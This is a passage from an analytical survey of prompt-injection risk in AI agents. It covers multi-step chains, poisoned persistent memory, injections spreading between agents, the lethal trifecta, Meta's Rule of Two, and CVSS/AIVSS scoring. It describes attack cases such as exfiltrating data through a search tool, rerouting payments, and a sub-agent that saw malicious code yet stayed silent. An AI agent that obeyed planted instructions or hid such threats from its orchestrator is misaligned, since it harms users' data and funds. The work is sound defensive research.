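People review long tasks less closely. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. It noted that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

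However, a long chain also gives an attack more chances to fail. In the eBay researchers' experiment, leaks succeeded less often when the agent had to send the secret in four pieces. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) measured risk at successive steps of a research assistant from NVIDIA. The assistant always searches documents and the web first, then summarizes what it finds, refines the summary with further searches and writes a final report.

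The researchers, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, put attack text either in the user's request (direct attacks) or in the search results (indirect attacks). They scored how far the attack had achieved its goal, from 0 to 1, after each of three stages (the summary, the refinement and the final report). They tested 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, which gave 2,310 runs and 6,930 scores.

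The average score for direct attacks rose slightly from the summary to the final report, from 0.42 to 0.44, while the average for indirect attacks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Ghosh and colleagues state that the last two steps reduced indirect risk by 68% and 65%, but two reductions of that size would have left a score of about 0.04. Multiplying 0.38 by 0.68 and 0.65 gives 0.17, so the percentages are probably the share of risk that remained after each step. If so, each step removed about a third of the risk, and the total reduction was about 55%.

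The rise for direct attacks is too small to show that they grew stronger. A language model assigned many of the scores, and in a sample of 99 outputs its scores exactly matched those of human reviewers 76.8% of the time. The direct and indirect attacks also had different goals. Half of the direct scenarios asked for information about making methamphetamine, while many indirect ones tried to add unrelated links or false claims to a report on another subject. Later steps may have removed the indirect material because it was off topic and kept the direct material because the user had asked for it.

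Risk did not always grow along a chain in the study. In one scenario, the planted instructions were meant to copy themselves from step to step, and that attack never succeeded. But attacks succeeded at least once in 19 of the 22 scenarios, so the later steps were not a reliable defense.

The result may not apply to agents that can act, because this assistant's tools could only read. If an injected agent sends an email at its first step, weakening the injection at the third step comes too late. The assistant also could not choose its next step, which removes one way for an attack to spread. The researchers put the attack text directly into the search results, but *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out that a real attack must first get the agent to retrieve the text. The starting score of 0.38 therefore probably overstates the risk from a planted document.

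### Memory that persists between sessions

An agent without memory starts each session with a fresh context, so planted text normally stops affecting the agent when the session ends. Many agents now save facts, preferences and summaries, then add the relevant ones to the context of later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) gives the example of an email that misrepresents where the user wants invoices sent. Without memory, the agent might leak one invoice. If it stores the false preference, it might leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

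The researchers tested five memory systems by joining office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into series of 3 to 35 sessions. They added planted text to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. The table shows how often an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna pursued the attacker's goal in later sessions. For the optimized attacks, another model had revised the planted text to suit each memory system.

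| Memory system | Runs with a later success, basic attack | Later sessions affected, basic attack | Runs with a later success, optimized attack | Later sessions affected, optimized attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 21.0% | 71.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 7.8% | 30.1% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 15.3% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 7.9% | 39.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 20.4% | 66.7% | 29.8% |

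At A-MEM's rate of 21%, one basic attack would misdirect about four of the next 20 sessions on average. With Letta, attacks succeeded in later sessions in few runs, but the share of affected sessions was still fairly high, so an entry that affected any later session probably affected most of them. This may be because Letta keeps part of its memory in the context of every session.

When an agent acts on a poisoned entry, it may also save a record of what it did, and that record can repeat the malicious instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, so deleting the original entry may not remove the instruction. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that shortening, summarizing and ranking memories did not reliably remove malicious instructions either.

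The effect was weaker when the memory already held a long, harmless history. After Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 earlier conversations, the share of later sessions affected fell in every system, to between 0% and 5.3%. Tests that start with an empty memory therefore probably overstate the risk for an established user. But in 45% of these runs on Memora, the attack still succeeded in at least one later session.

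Memory also makes a compromise more likely, because the agent can encounter planted text in a session where it reads nothing from outside and a filter on incoming email has nothing to check. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that outside content can get an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The memory affects the assistant's behavior only when a later conversation makes it relevant. An agent might also save an instruction in a session with read-only tools and carry it out in a later session with an email tool.

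*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents that readily save and retrieve memories perform better on long tasks but give attackers more opportunities. *Zombie Agents* recommends recording where each memory came from and checking any tool call that a retrieved memory influences. With the source recorded, a host could treat a preference from an email differently from one the user typed.

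### Links to other agents

In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator typically divides a task among sub-agents with different tools. This separation can look safer than it is, because the agents exchange text. Even if the agent that reads the web cannot run code, it can pass an instruction from a web page to an agent that can.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this on the open-source frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller version of each. In the main experiment, a user asked the system to open a web page with planted text, and an attack counted as successful if the system tried to run the attacker's code. The experiment used two wordings of the request and three versions of the planted text, with ten runs for each combination.

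Average success rates ranged from 45% to 64% across five setups, compared with 0% to 1% for injection templates from earlier research. (Simple averages of the paper's rates for each model are somewhat higher, at 49% to 77%.) Rates for individual combinations of model and setup ranged from 2% to 100%.

The attacks worked because the sub-agent that read the page included the attacker's request in its own status report. The orchestrator trusted the report and assigned the next step to an agent that could run code. Triedman and colleagues describe this as a confused deputy problem. In several runs, a sub-agent recognized the code as malicious but did not tell the orchestrator, which then had it run. A safety check in one agent therefore may not protect the others.

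These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison with earlier templates also does not show that several agents are riskier than one, because the researchers wrote the new attacks for multi-agent systems. A fairer test would give a single agent the same tools and planted text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* offers some evidence that using several agents amplifies the risk, and reports that GPT-4o had seemed cautious on a code task when it worked alone.

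An injection could also spread beyond one system if agents pass it on to other agents. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested this with pairs of agents that exchanged messages, then lost their context but kept their files. The researchers put self-spreading instructions, refined through an automated search, into the first agent's files and measured how often each infected agent got the next one to save them.

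How far injected instructions spread depended heavily on where an agent saved them. The host loaded one file, which agents could edit, into the system prompt at the start of every session. When the instructions were in that file, 55% of meetings infected the next agent. The rate was only 17% when they were in another file, usually because the infected agent never tried to pass them on. An infection tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the probability that a meeting infects another agent. That threshold is about two agents at 55% and six at 17%.

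Several things slowed the spread. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them nearly immune, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part even without one. Agents with work to do often failed to pass on the injected instructions. In a separate test with a team of six coding agents, the instructions spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other. On a simulated social network, the researchers could make text spread well through posts only by adding a conventional computer virus. They call the risk "real but currently limited." Because they infected the first agent themselves, their results describe what happens after a compromise and don't measure how likely one is.

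Developers can also restrict what agents send each other. OpenAI recommends fixed output formats between steps, so that a sub-agent can return only certain fields, such as a date and a price. This leaves little room for an injected instruction, although OpenAI acknowledges that some risk remains. A fixed format also would not suit a sub-agent whose job is to write a summary.

### One design with many users

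An attack can affect many agents that never communicate if they share a design. *AgentSys* notes that an attacker can plant instructions across many web pages and wait for different users' agents to read them. In *Hidden in Memory*, the same planted texts caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories.

Adding users increases the total harm, and many failures may happen at once, but it doesn't directly change the chance that a given attempt succeeds against one of them. A popular product is also a more attractive target, so attackers may put more effort into attacking it. The flaw in Claude for Chrome, for example, was worth finding because it could expose anyone who used the assistant alongside a malicious extension.

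A shared design can also let one repair protect everyone, as Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did. If customers run their own copies of an agent, some will remain vulnerable until they install the update. A vendor should therefore consider the combined loss to all its customers and how quickly it can deliver a fix, while a company that uses the product can reasonably focus on its own loss.

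## Rules that forbid dangerous combinations

After listing an agent's inputs, tools, permissions and amplification factors, a designer still has to decide whether the agent is too dangerous to run. The simplest published models base this decision only on whether certain properties occur together. The designer can therefore get a yes-or-no answer before building the agent, without estimating how often injections succeed.

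### The lethal trifecta

One such rule is the lethal trifecta, which Willison proposed in June 2025. It warns against combining three properties:

- **Private data:** the agent can access data that its user wants to keep private.
- **Untrusted content:** text or images that an attacker controls can reach the model.
- **External communication:** the agent can send data out in a way that an attacker could use to steal it.

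His argument has four premises:

1. A model follows instructions in the content it reads and cannot reliably judge them by where they came from.
2. An attacker who gets text into the context may therefore be able to direct the agent's tools.
3. If those tools can both read private data and send data out, the attacker can have the agent read the data and send it to them.
4. No known filter or warning to the model prevents this every time.

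Willison concludes that the only reliable protection is to remove at least one of the three properties.

The fourth premise is the most contested. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep rephrasing an instruction until one version gets through. After the 720 failed injection attempts on Claude Code, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have titled its article "defeating the lethal trifecta." But those attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and Rehberger got the same automatic mode to run malicious code.

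The rule is more useful for ruling out data theft than for predicting it. An agent that really lacks one of the three properties cannot leak data to an attacker through planted text, whatever the model does. An agent with all three will not necessarily leak data, since the model may ignore the text.

The trifecta covers only data theft. When the ChatGPT Atlas agent sent a forged resignation letter, the letter was harmful whether or not an attacker received any data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) widens the third property from communication to external action, which includes changing databases and writing to persistent memory. But its version still applies only to agents with access to privileged data, so it would not flag an agent that reads public web pages and can delete a company's website.

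### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these harms. It draws on the trifecta and on a 2019 rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. As Willison explains, Chromium's developers may combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

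- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

B includes source code and the settings of live products, and C includes any action that changes something. An agent that reads web pages and can pay bills from a company's account would have all three properties, even if it never sees a private document.

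The rule applies to each session separately, so an agent could read strangers' email in one session and pay bills in another. Persistent memory can undermine this separation. An annotated copy of Meta's post on a security weblog, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raises the question of whether C includes changes to the agent's own internal state. It would be safer to assume that it does, and to treat memories from outside sources as untrusted input in every later session.

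If a task requires all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously. Either a person must approve its actions or the developer must provide "another reliable means of validation."

### The email example

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarizes new mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to gather private messages and forward them to the attacker. This attack requires all three properties, so the developer can stop it by removing any one of them.

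To keep B and C, the developer lets Email-Bot process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The spam email then never reaches the model. But Email-Bot can no longer help with mail from strangers, and the filter has the same weaknesses as any other check on senders.

To keep A and C, the developer removes the sensitive data, for example by running Email-Bot in a test environment. An injection may still succeed there, but there is no sensitive data to steal. This would suit development but not a finished product, since users want the assistant to work with their real inboxes.

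To keep A and B, the developer lets Email-Bot send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. This probably preserves the most useful functions. But *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker may want to reach a trusted recipient. An injected email could ask the user's coworker to approve a risky action or ignore a security alert. A user who checks every draft might catch this, unless approval fatigue sets in, but could still miss data hidden in invisible characters.

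Two of these versions of Email-Bot still have the third property in a restricted form, since one reads some email and another sends some. Meta's other examples work similarly. A travel assistant can book a hotel once the user confirms, but it can't visit web addresses that it constructed itself. An internal coding agent can change live systems, but a filter traces who wrote each source and blocks untrusted ones. A web research assistant comes closer to losing a property completely, because its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins, although it still sees whatever the user typed. In practice, the rule requires developers to restrict at least one property tightly and to judge whether the restriction is tight enough.

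### Switching during a session

Meta says an agent can safely move from one permitted pair to another within a session. In its example, an agent starts with A and C so it can use the internet. It then makes a one-way switch to B, and the developer disables communication while the agent accesses internal systems.

Suppose a user wants to compare a competitor's published prices with their own company's confidential costs. The agent first visits the competitor's website while it has no access to internal files. The host then turns off the browser and every other tool that could send data or change anything before giving the agent the cost files. An instruction planted on the website may still distort the comparison, but it cannot make the agent send the costs to anyone.

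The host can't turn the browser back on until it clears the context, which now contains both the stranger's text and the confidential costs. The order also matters, because if the agent read the costs before visiting the website, its web requests could leak them.

Meta omits implementation details but tells developers to focus on preventing an attack from completing the path from A to B to C. The host should make the switch, because a misled model might fail to make it.

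### The dispute over "safe" pairs

Meta's original diagram labeled each pair of properties "safe." Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked that the rule covers state changes but objected to this label. He argued that an agent with A and C can do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. Making an exception for that pair would correct the rule but make it less simple.

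Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private systems or data. An agent without B, such as one in a tight sandbox, can communicate and change things freely, but not in any system that matters to its user's security. Meta accepted the criticism and changed "safe" to "lower risk" in the diagram. It described the rule as a minimum bar for preventing the most serious effects of prompt injection, not a sufficient level of security.

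Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule's result depend heavily on what counts as sensitive. Consider an agent that reads public comments and replies from a company's official account. A developer who takes B to mean only private data would conclude that the agent has just A and C, and would let it run unsupervised. On Ayzenberg's reading, the official account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties.

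The other two pairs also leave some risk. Planted text can make an agent with A and B give its user a false account number, and the user may then send money to that account. Meta classes misinformation in a response as a lower-consequence outcome, which seems too mild here. An agent with B and C could delete the wrong files by mistake, even without an attacker. Meta says the rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that developers should use it alongside least privilege.

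### Deciding which properties an agent has

The rules depend on yes-or-no judgments about properties that can be hard to identify. In August 2025, Willison described an attack on the code editor Cursor through Jira, a service that companies use to track their work. Companies often connect Jira to Zendesk, a customer support service, so that incoming support emails automatically become tickets. An outsider could therefore plant text in a ticket that looks internal and get a developer's agent to leak an access token. Cursor recommended connecting only to servers that use trusted content. Willison thought this would be difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model.

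A single web page can mix trusted and untrusted text. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that labels a page row by row and masks the untrusted parts. Rows are untrusted by default. The system discards any rule that would mark more than half of a page's rows as trusted, because that rule has probably matched too much. The system also stops trusting any row that repeats four or more characters from an untrusted row. Using one label for the whole page is simpler, but the developer then has to treat almost every page with comments or ads as untrusted.

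External communication can be just as hard to recognize. In September 2025, the researcher Abi Raghuram reported a flaw in the agent of Notion, an app for notes and shared documents. The agent's web search tool, which a designer could easily have classified as read-only, accepted web addresses as queries. Hidden text in a PDF could therefore get the agent to send a company's client list to an attacker by "searching" for an address that contained the list.

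Whether data is sensitive depends partly on whom it belongs to. Ayush Paul got Claude to spell out its user's name, home city and employer by following links. Many people publish those facts themselves, but revealing them could endanger someone who is hiding from a stalker. A cautious designer can treat data as sensitive whenever there is doubt, but then most useful agents will count as having all three properties.

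### Agents that need all three

Some tasks need the full combination. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an email assistant to reply to a message with the information its sender wants, using the user's recent mail. The assistant has to read the sender's text, search private messages and send a reply. A coding agent that searches public bug reports while working on confidential code needs a similar combination.

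Under Meta's rule, a person can supervise such an agent, which is practical if it acts only occasionally. Meta acknowledges that the rule won't fit some popular uses, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective, and is researching whether other AI systems could supervise them. AI supervision might well be better than an inattentive person, but the rule would lose its main advantage, which is that its protection doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

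### Applying the rule to a team

A developer might try to satisfy the Rule of Two by dividing the three properties among several agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) shows why this can fail. Alhindi built a team of five agents that pays a company's suppliers. One reads email, and the others check invoices, approve payments, make payments and coordinate the work. Each agent follows the rule on its own, but the agents pass text to one another.

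Alhindi therefore traces which agents in the team untrusted text can reach, either directly or through other agents, and which agents private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if both can reach the same agent and that agent can change state or send something out of the system. In this team, every agent except the one that reads email meets that condition.

Alhindi then sent the team a genuine invoice with a planted note about changing the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and that agent changed the account 7 times. No money went to the attacker, because the invoice had been approved with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

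Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note did not reach any agent and no account changed. The 7-in-40 rate comes from one team, one email and a small model, GPT-4o mini, so it is weak evidence about other systems. The program should work with other models because it never passes the note on. Like other fixed formats, it would not suit a team that needs the full text.

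This kind of check also requires a team whose members and connections are fixed in advance. If agents can create new agents while they work, the developer has to repeat the analysis as the team changes.

### Lowering privileges to match the author

David C endorses the principle that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. The principle came from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X, and it doesn't involve counting properties. A company would not give a random outsider access to its privileged tools, so it should not give that access to a model reading the outsider's email. If the context contains text from several people, the model should presumably keep only the privileges they all share.

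The three rules can give different results for the same design, as the table of four hypothetical designs shows. The results come from applying each rule literally, using Ayzenberg's broad reading of B.

| Design | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Lowered privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes strangers' email together with the user's private mail, but cannot send or change anything | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, because strangers may not read the user's mail |
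| Reads public web pages and can pay from a company account, but sees no private data | Allowed | Needs supervision | Forbidden, because strangers may not use the account |
| Answers messages from employees only, using all personnel files | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only for files the employee may see |
| Reads a customer's message, looks up that customer's order and replies | Forbidden | Needs supervision | Allowed, because the customer may see the order |

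The trifecta rule allows the payment agent because nobody can steal private data through it. Lowering privileges is usually the strictest of the three rules, and it is the only one that stops an employee from using the agent to read a colleague's personnel file. But it allows the customer service agent, because the rule depends on whose data the agent handles. Allowing that agent is safe only if the order tool rejects requests for other customers' records.

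Forbidding the email summary seems too strict, since only the user sees the result and the stranger gains no access to the mail. The planted text could still distort the summary, but it could do that even if the agent read nothing else. A developer could reasonably apply the principle to actions and disclosures rather than to everything the model reads.

The principle also requires the host to know who wrote each piece of text, which is often difficult. An email agent that loses its user's privileges whenever it opens a stranger's message can do little with that message. The designer can avoid this problem by having one model read the message and another decide what to do.

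### Separating planning from reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Several of these designs still let the system as a whole read strangers' text, use private data and send messages, but they break this dangerous combination by preventing the untrusted text from influencing which actions the system takes.

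In the plan-then-execute design, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside content. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can change the body of the email, but it can't add another action or change the recipient.

The dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. If the privileged model needs an email address from a message, the quarantined model finds it and stores it under a label, such as a variable name. The privileged model then calls the mail tool with the label as the recipient, and ordinary software fills in the address when the call runs.

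CaMeL, a 2025 system from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, develops this idea further. A trusted model turns the user's request into a short program, and the software that runs the program tracks where each value came from. In Alhindi's example, a policy blocks a payment if the recipient's details came from an email.

Alhindi's other experiment shows why tracking the source of each value is useful. On banking and messaging tasks from AgentDojo, restricting the agent to the functions each task needed reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 48% to 7%. The remaining attacks used only permitted functions. About half sent money to the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill. A rule about where the recipient came from could catch these payments even though the function itself is permitted.

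These designs still leave an attacker some influence. If the user asks the agent to reply to an attacker's email, text planted in that email can affect the contents of the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a quarantined model can still hide sensitive data in its draft, if it has been given any, or write an injection aimed at the recipient's agent. The designs therefore protect the agent's choice of actions better than the content of its messages.

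These rules can also make an agent less useful, though how much depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an email and calendar assistant, because a stranger's text should rarely determine which actions it takes. *Twin Agent* (2026) gives a less optimistic assessment of separation in general. An agent that plans first cannot use what it discovers along the way unless the system lets it revise the plan. Restricting what the reading model can report often makes the agent less useful or requires a custom workflow for each task.

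*Trident* (2026) describes a compromise in which the planning model can send questions to the reading model, but the answers must fit a format fixed in advance. If the format is yes-or-no, an attacker can choose only between two options that the planner already accounts for. Even short text fields may be risky. One of the designs in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper converts untrusted software documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of up to 30 characters. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a post about the paper, Willison (2025) suspects that a creative attacker could fit a harmful instruction into 30 characters.

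Only the developer of an application can build it in one of these ways. Users who connect tools they choose to a finished assistant cannot separate its planning from its reading, so Willison advises them to avoid the trifecta altogether.

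## Graded scales and numerical scores

Yes-or-no rules don't reflect partial improvements. An inbox that accepts mail only from colleagues is less exposed than one that accepts mail from anyone, but a yes-or-no rule has to either count both as untrusted or treat one as fully trusted. Graded models rate how much of each property an agent has. Some leave the ratings as a list, while others combine them into a single number.

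### Seven dimensions of flexibility

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, reviewed 128 papers on agent security and described an agent's design along seven dimensions. Each dimension is a continuous range of flexibility, which they illustrate with three levels. The last column of the table shows what they think each dimension mainly affects.

| Dimension | Least flexible | Moderately flexible | Most flexible | Main effect |
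|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No external data | Predefined external data | Any external data | Attack surface |
| Memory | None | Within a session | Across sessions | Attack surface |
| Tool | None | Known tools | Any tools | Attack surface |
| Workflow | Simple chatbot | Steps fixed by the developer | Steps chosen by the model | Model errors |
| Access sensitivity | No sensitive data | Predefined sensitive data | Any sensitive data | Severity |
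| Action | Responses only | Responses and retrieval | Responses, retrieval and execution | Severity |
| User interface | Text only | Image previews | Interactive web elements | Severity |

"Execution" includes anything that changes the agent's environment, such as writing a file, sending an email or running a command. The name "input trust" can be confusing because its most flexible level means the least trustworthy input.

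The first three dimensions widen the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can get text or data into the agent. Workflow affects the model's errors, since a model that chooses its own steps gives an attacker more chances to redirect it and can act on facts it has made up. The last three dimensions determine how much harm a successful attack can do.

This division is close to the distinction between likelihood and impact, but some dimensions, such as memory and the user interface, belong on both sides.

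A three-level scale can also miss an important difference. An email agent that only saves drafts and one that sends them would both get the highest rating for action, because saving a draft counts as a change. A designer could place the drafting agent slightly lower on the continuous range, but Kim and colleagues don't explain how. They don't include human approval as a dimension, because they count it as a defense.

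They also don't combine the ratings. Three levels on seven dimensions give 2,187 possible profiles, and one agent is clearly more flexible than another only if it rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. An agent with long-term memory and no sensitive data can't be ranked against one with sensitive data and no long-term memory unless somebody decides which dimension matters more.

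### How the researchers assess real agents

Kim and colleagues name products as examples of individual levels, but they don't rate any agent on all seven dimensions. Instead, they check each of six open-source agents for ten kinds of defense. Three are coding agents (Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) and three are web agents (Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern).

The coding agents mostly restrict actions, and all three ask the user to approve sensitive ones. The web agents rely more on filtering pages and hiding credentials from the model. None of the web agents asks the user to approve high-impact actions such as purchases, although they continually read text written by strangers. None of the six agents tracks how untrusted data moves through it.

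The researchers also examined five known vulnerabilities in AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent. In one, planted text on a web page could make the agent overwrite a settings file, which gave the attacker control of the computer after a restart. AutoGPT's developers made the file read-only. This prevents the overwriting but doesn't stop the model from following the planted text. The other patches also targeted the consequences of an injection. Kim and colleagues recommend adding input filters and data tracking. Limiting the consequences first seems reasonable because adaptive attackers defeat most filters, but each patch blocked only one route of attack.

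These case studies show which defenses are missing, but they don't test whether attacks are more successful against agents with higher ratings on the seven dimensions. The link between flexibility and risk is therefore based on the researchers' reading of the literature.

### CVSS, the standard score for software flaws

Most companies with hundreds of known software flaws use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which to fix first. It rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains the system. EchoLeak's two severity ratings were CVSS scores.

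To score a flaw in CVSS version 4.0, an assessor answers a fixed set of questions. Some are about the attack, including whether it works over the internet, how complex it is, what access the attacker needs first and whether a user has to do something. Others are about the harm to confidentiality, integrity (whether data and behavior remain correct) and availability, which the assessor rates separately for the flawed system and for other systems the attack can reach. The second rating is particularly important for agents, because their tools connect them to many other systems.

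OWASP explains that experts sorted the possible combinations of answers into groups of similar severity and gave each group a score. The calculator looks up the group's score, rather than simply adding up the answers, and lowers it if the flaw is less severe than the worst case in the group.

### The ten factors in AIVSS

CVSS was not designed for agents, and the same flaw may do more harm in an agent than in ordinary software. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker run database commands. This is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but much worse in an agent that can also interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

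OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) therefore starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to ten properties of the agent. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026, as announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). Assessors score each property, called an amplification factor, as 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
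| Autonomy | A person is always involved | Acts alone only in sandboxes or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and retrieval | Natural language drives planning and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
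| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, such as per tool | Takes on roles or crosses between customers' systems |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex network of agents |
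| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

None of the factors directly measures who can write the content the agent reads or how sensitive the agent's data is. The CVSS score partly covers both through its metrics for the attacker's access and the harm to confidentiality.

### The formula and a worked example

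Let *C* be the CVSS score and *F* the sum of the ten factors. The formula has two steps:

Uplift = (10 − *C*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*C* + uplift) × *M*

The first step adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 to the score, and the agent's factors determine how much. *T*, the threat multiplier, is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 by default because an attacker can often reuse a published prompt injection with little technical work. *M*, the mitigation factor, is 1 (the default) for weak or no mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the assessor can show to be effective.

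The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place. A score of at least 9 is critical, 7 to 8.9 is high, 4 to 6.9 is medium, and anything below 4 is low.

In one of OWASP's ten examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running online assistant over a conversation, so that it gives inaccurate answers without triggering any monitoring. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is complex and does little direct harm. Of the ten risk factors, language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification each score 1, autonomy scores 0.5, and the other three score 0, for a total of 6.5.

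Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The agent's properties have raised the flaw's severity from low to high. When the uplift is larger than the CVSS score, as it is here, OWASP recommends restricting the agent before working on the flaw itself, for example by shortening the agent's memory or adding human oversight. This advice suits prompt injection because developers can't fully fix the underlying weakness.

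However, the result depends on a debatable rating. The assistant gets 1 for self-modification because the attack changes its goal. In the rubric, a 1 is for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can change only its prompts or settings gets 0.5. With a 0.5, the sum would be 6 and the final score 6.7, which is medium.

### What changed from version 0.5

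Version 0.5 did average the two parts. The formula that OWASP gave there was:

AIVSS = ((*C* + *F*) ÷ 2) × *T*

AIVSS gave the flaw and the agent equal weight, so a simple agent could make a severe flaw look moderate. In one example, an attacker adds malicious code to an open-source library and takes over any machine that runs an agent built on it. CVSS rates the flaw at 9.3, but the agent's factors summed to only 1, so the AIVSS score was 5, or medium. OWASP defended this result because the agent's abilities hardly affected the initial compromise, but a complete takeover is just as harmful when the agent on the machine is simple.

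In version 0.8, the CVSS score is a minimum before any reduction for mitigations. The new version also replaced the goal-driven planning factor with a language factor, added the mitigation factor and re-rated the examples. The table compares five scenarios that have the same CVSS score in both versions.

| Scenario | CVSS | Factor sum, v0.5 | Score, v0.5 | Factor sum, v0.8 | Score, v0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
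| Misuse of powerful tools | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 (high) | 9.0 | 9.9 (critical) |
| Compromised library | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 (medium) | 6.5 | 9.7 (critical) |
| False data sent to a water treatment agent | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 (medium) | 7.5 | 9.2 (critical) |
| Poisoned reference database | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 (medium) | 7.5 | 8.9 (high) |
| Gradual change of an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 (low) | 6.5 | 7.1 (high) |

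The formula accounts for only part of the increase. In the last scenario, the new formula with the old factor sum would give 5.2, and the old formula with the new sum would give 4.2. The factor sum for the compromised library rose from 1 to 6.5 even though the scenario barely changed, which suggests the ratings depend heavily on how assessors interpret the factors.

Scores are also closer together in the new version. The ten examples ranged from 3.0 to 8.7 in version 0.5 but range from 7.1 to 10.0 in version 0.8, where seven are critical and three are high. All ten assume weak or no mitigations, so a well-defended agent would score lower. But the formula itself also compresses the scores. Before mitigation, it is equivalent to a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10:

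*C* × (1 − *w*) + 10 × *w*, where *w* = (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

For an agent whose factors sum to 8, with the default threat multiplier, *w* is 0.776. A trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 2 would then get an AIVSS score of 8.2, and a severe flaw with a CVSS score of 9 would get 9.8, so a seven-point difference shrinks to 1.6. This makes AIVSS less useful for deciding which of an agent's flaws to fix first, although it still ranks them in the same order as CVSS if the factors are the same for each flaw.

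The mitigation factor has a larger effect, and it lowers the score. Because it multiplies the whole score, a flaw with strong mitigations can score at most 6.7, and one with partial mitigations at most 8.3. If an assessor accepts a developer's claim of strong mitigation, even the worst flaw drops to medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigations as provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations report their results.

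Version 0.5 promised a version 1.0 in the near future, but version 0.8 still appears to be the latest.

### Arithmetic on ordinal ratings

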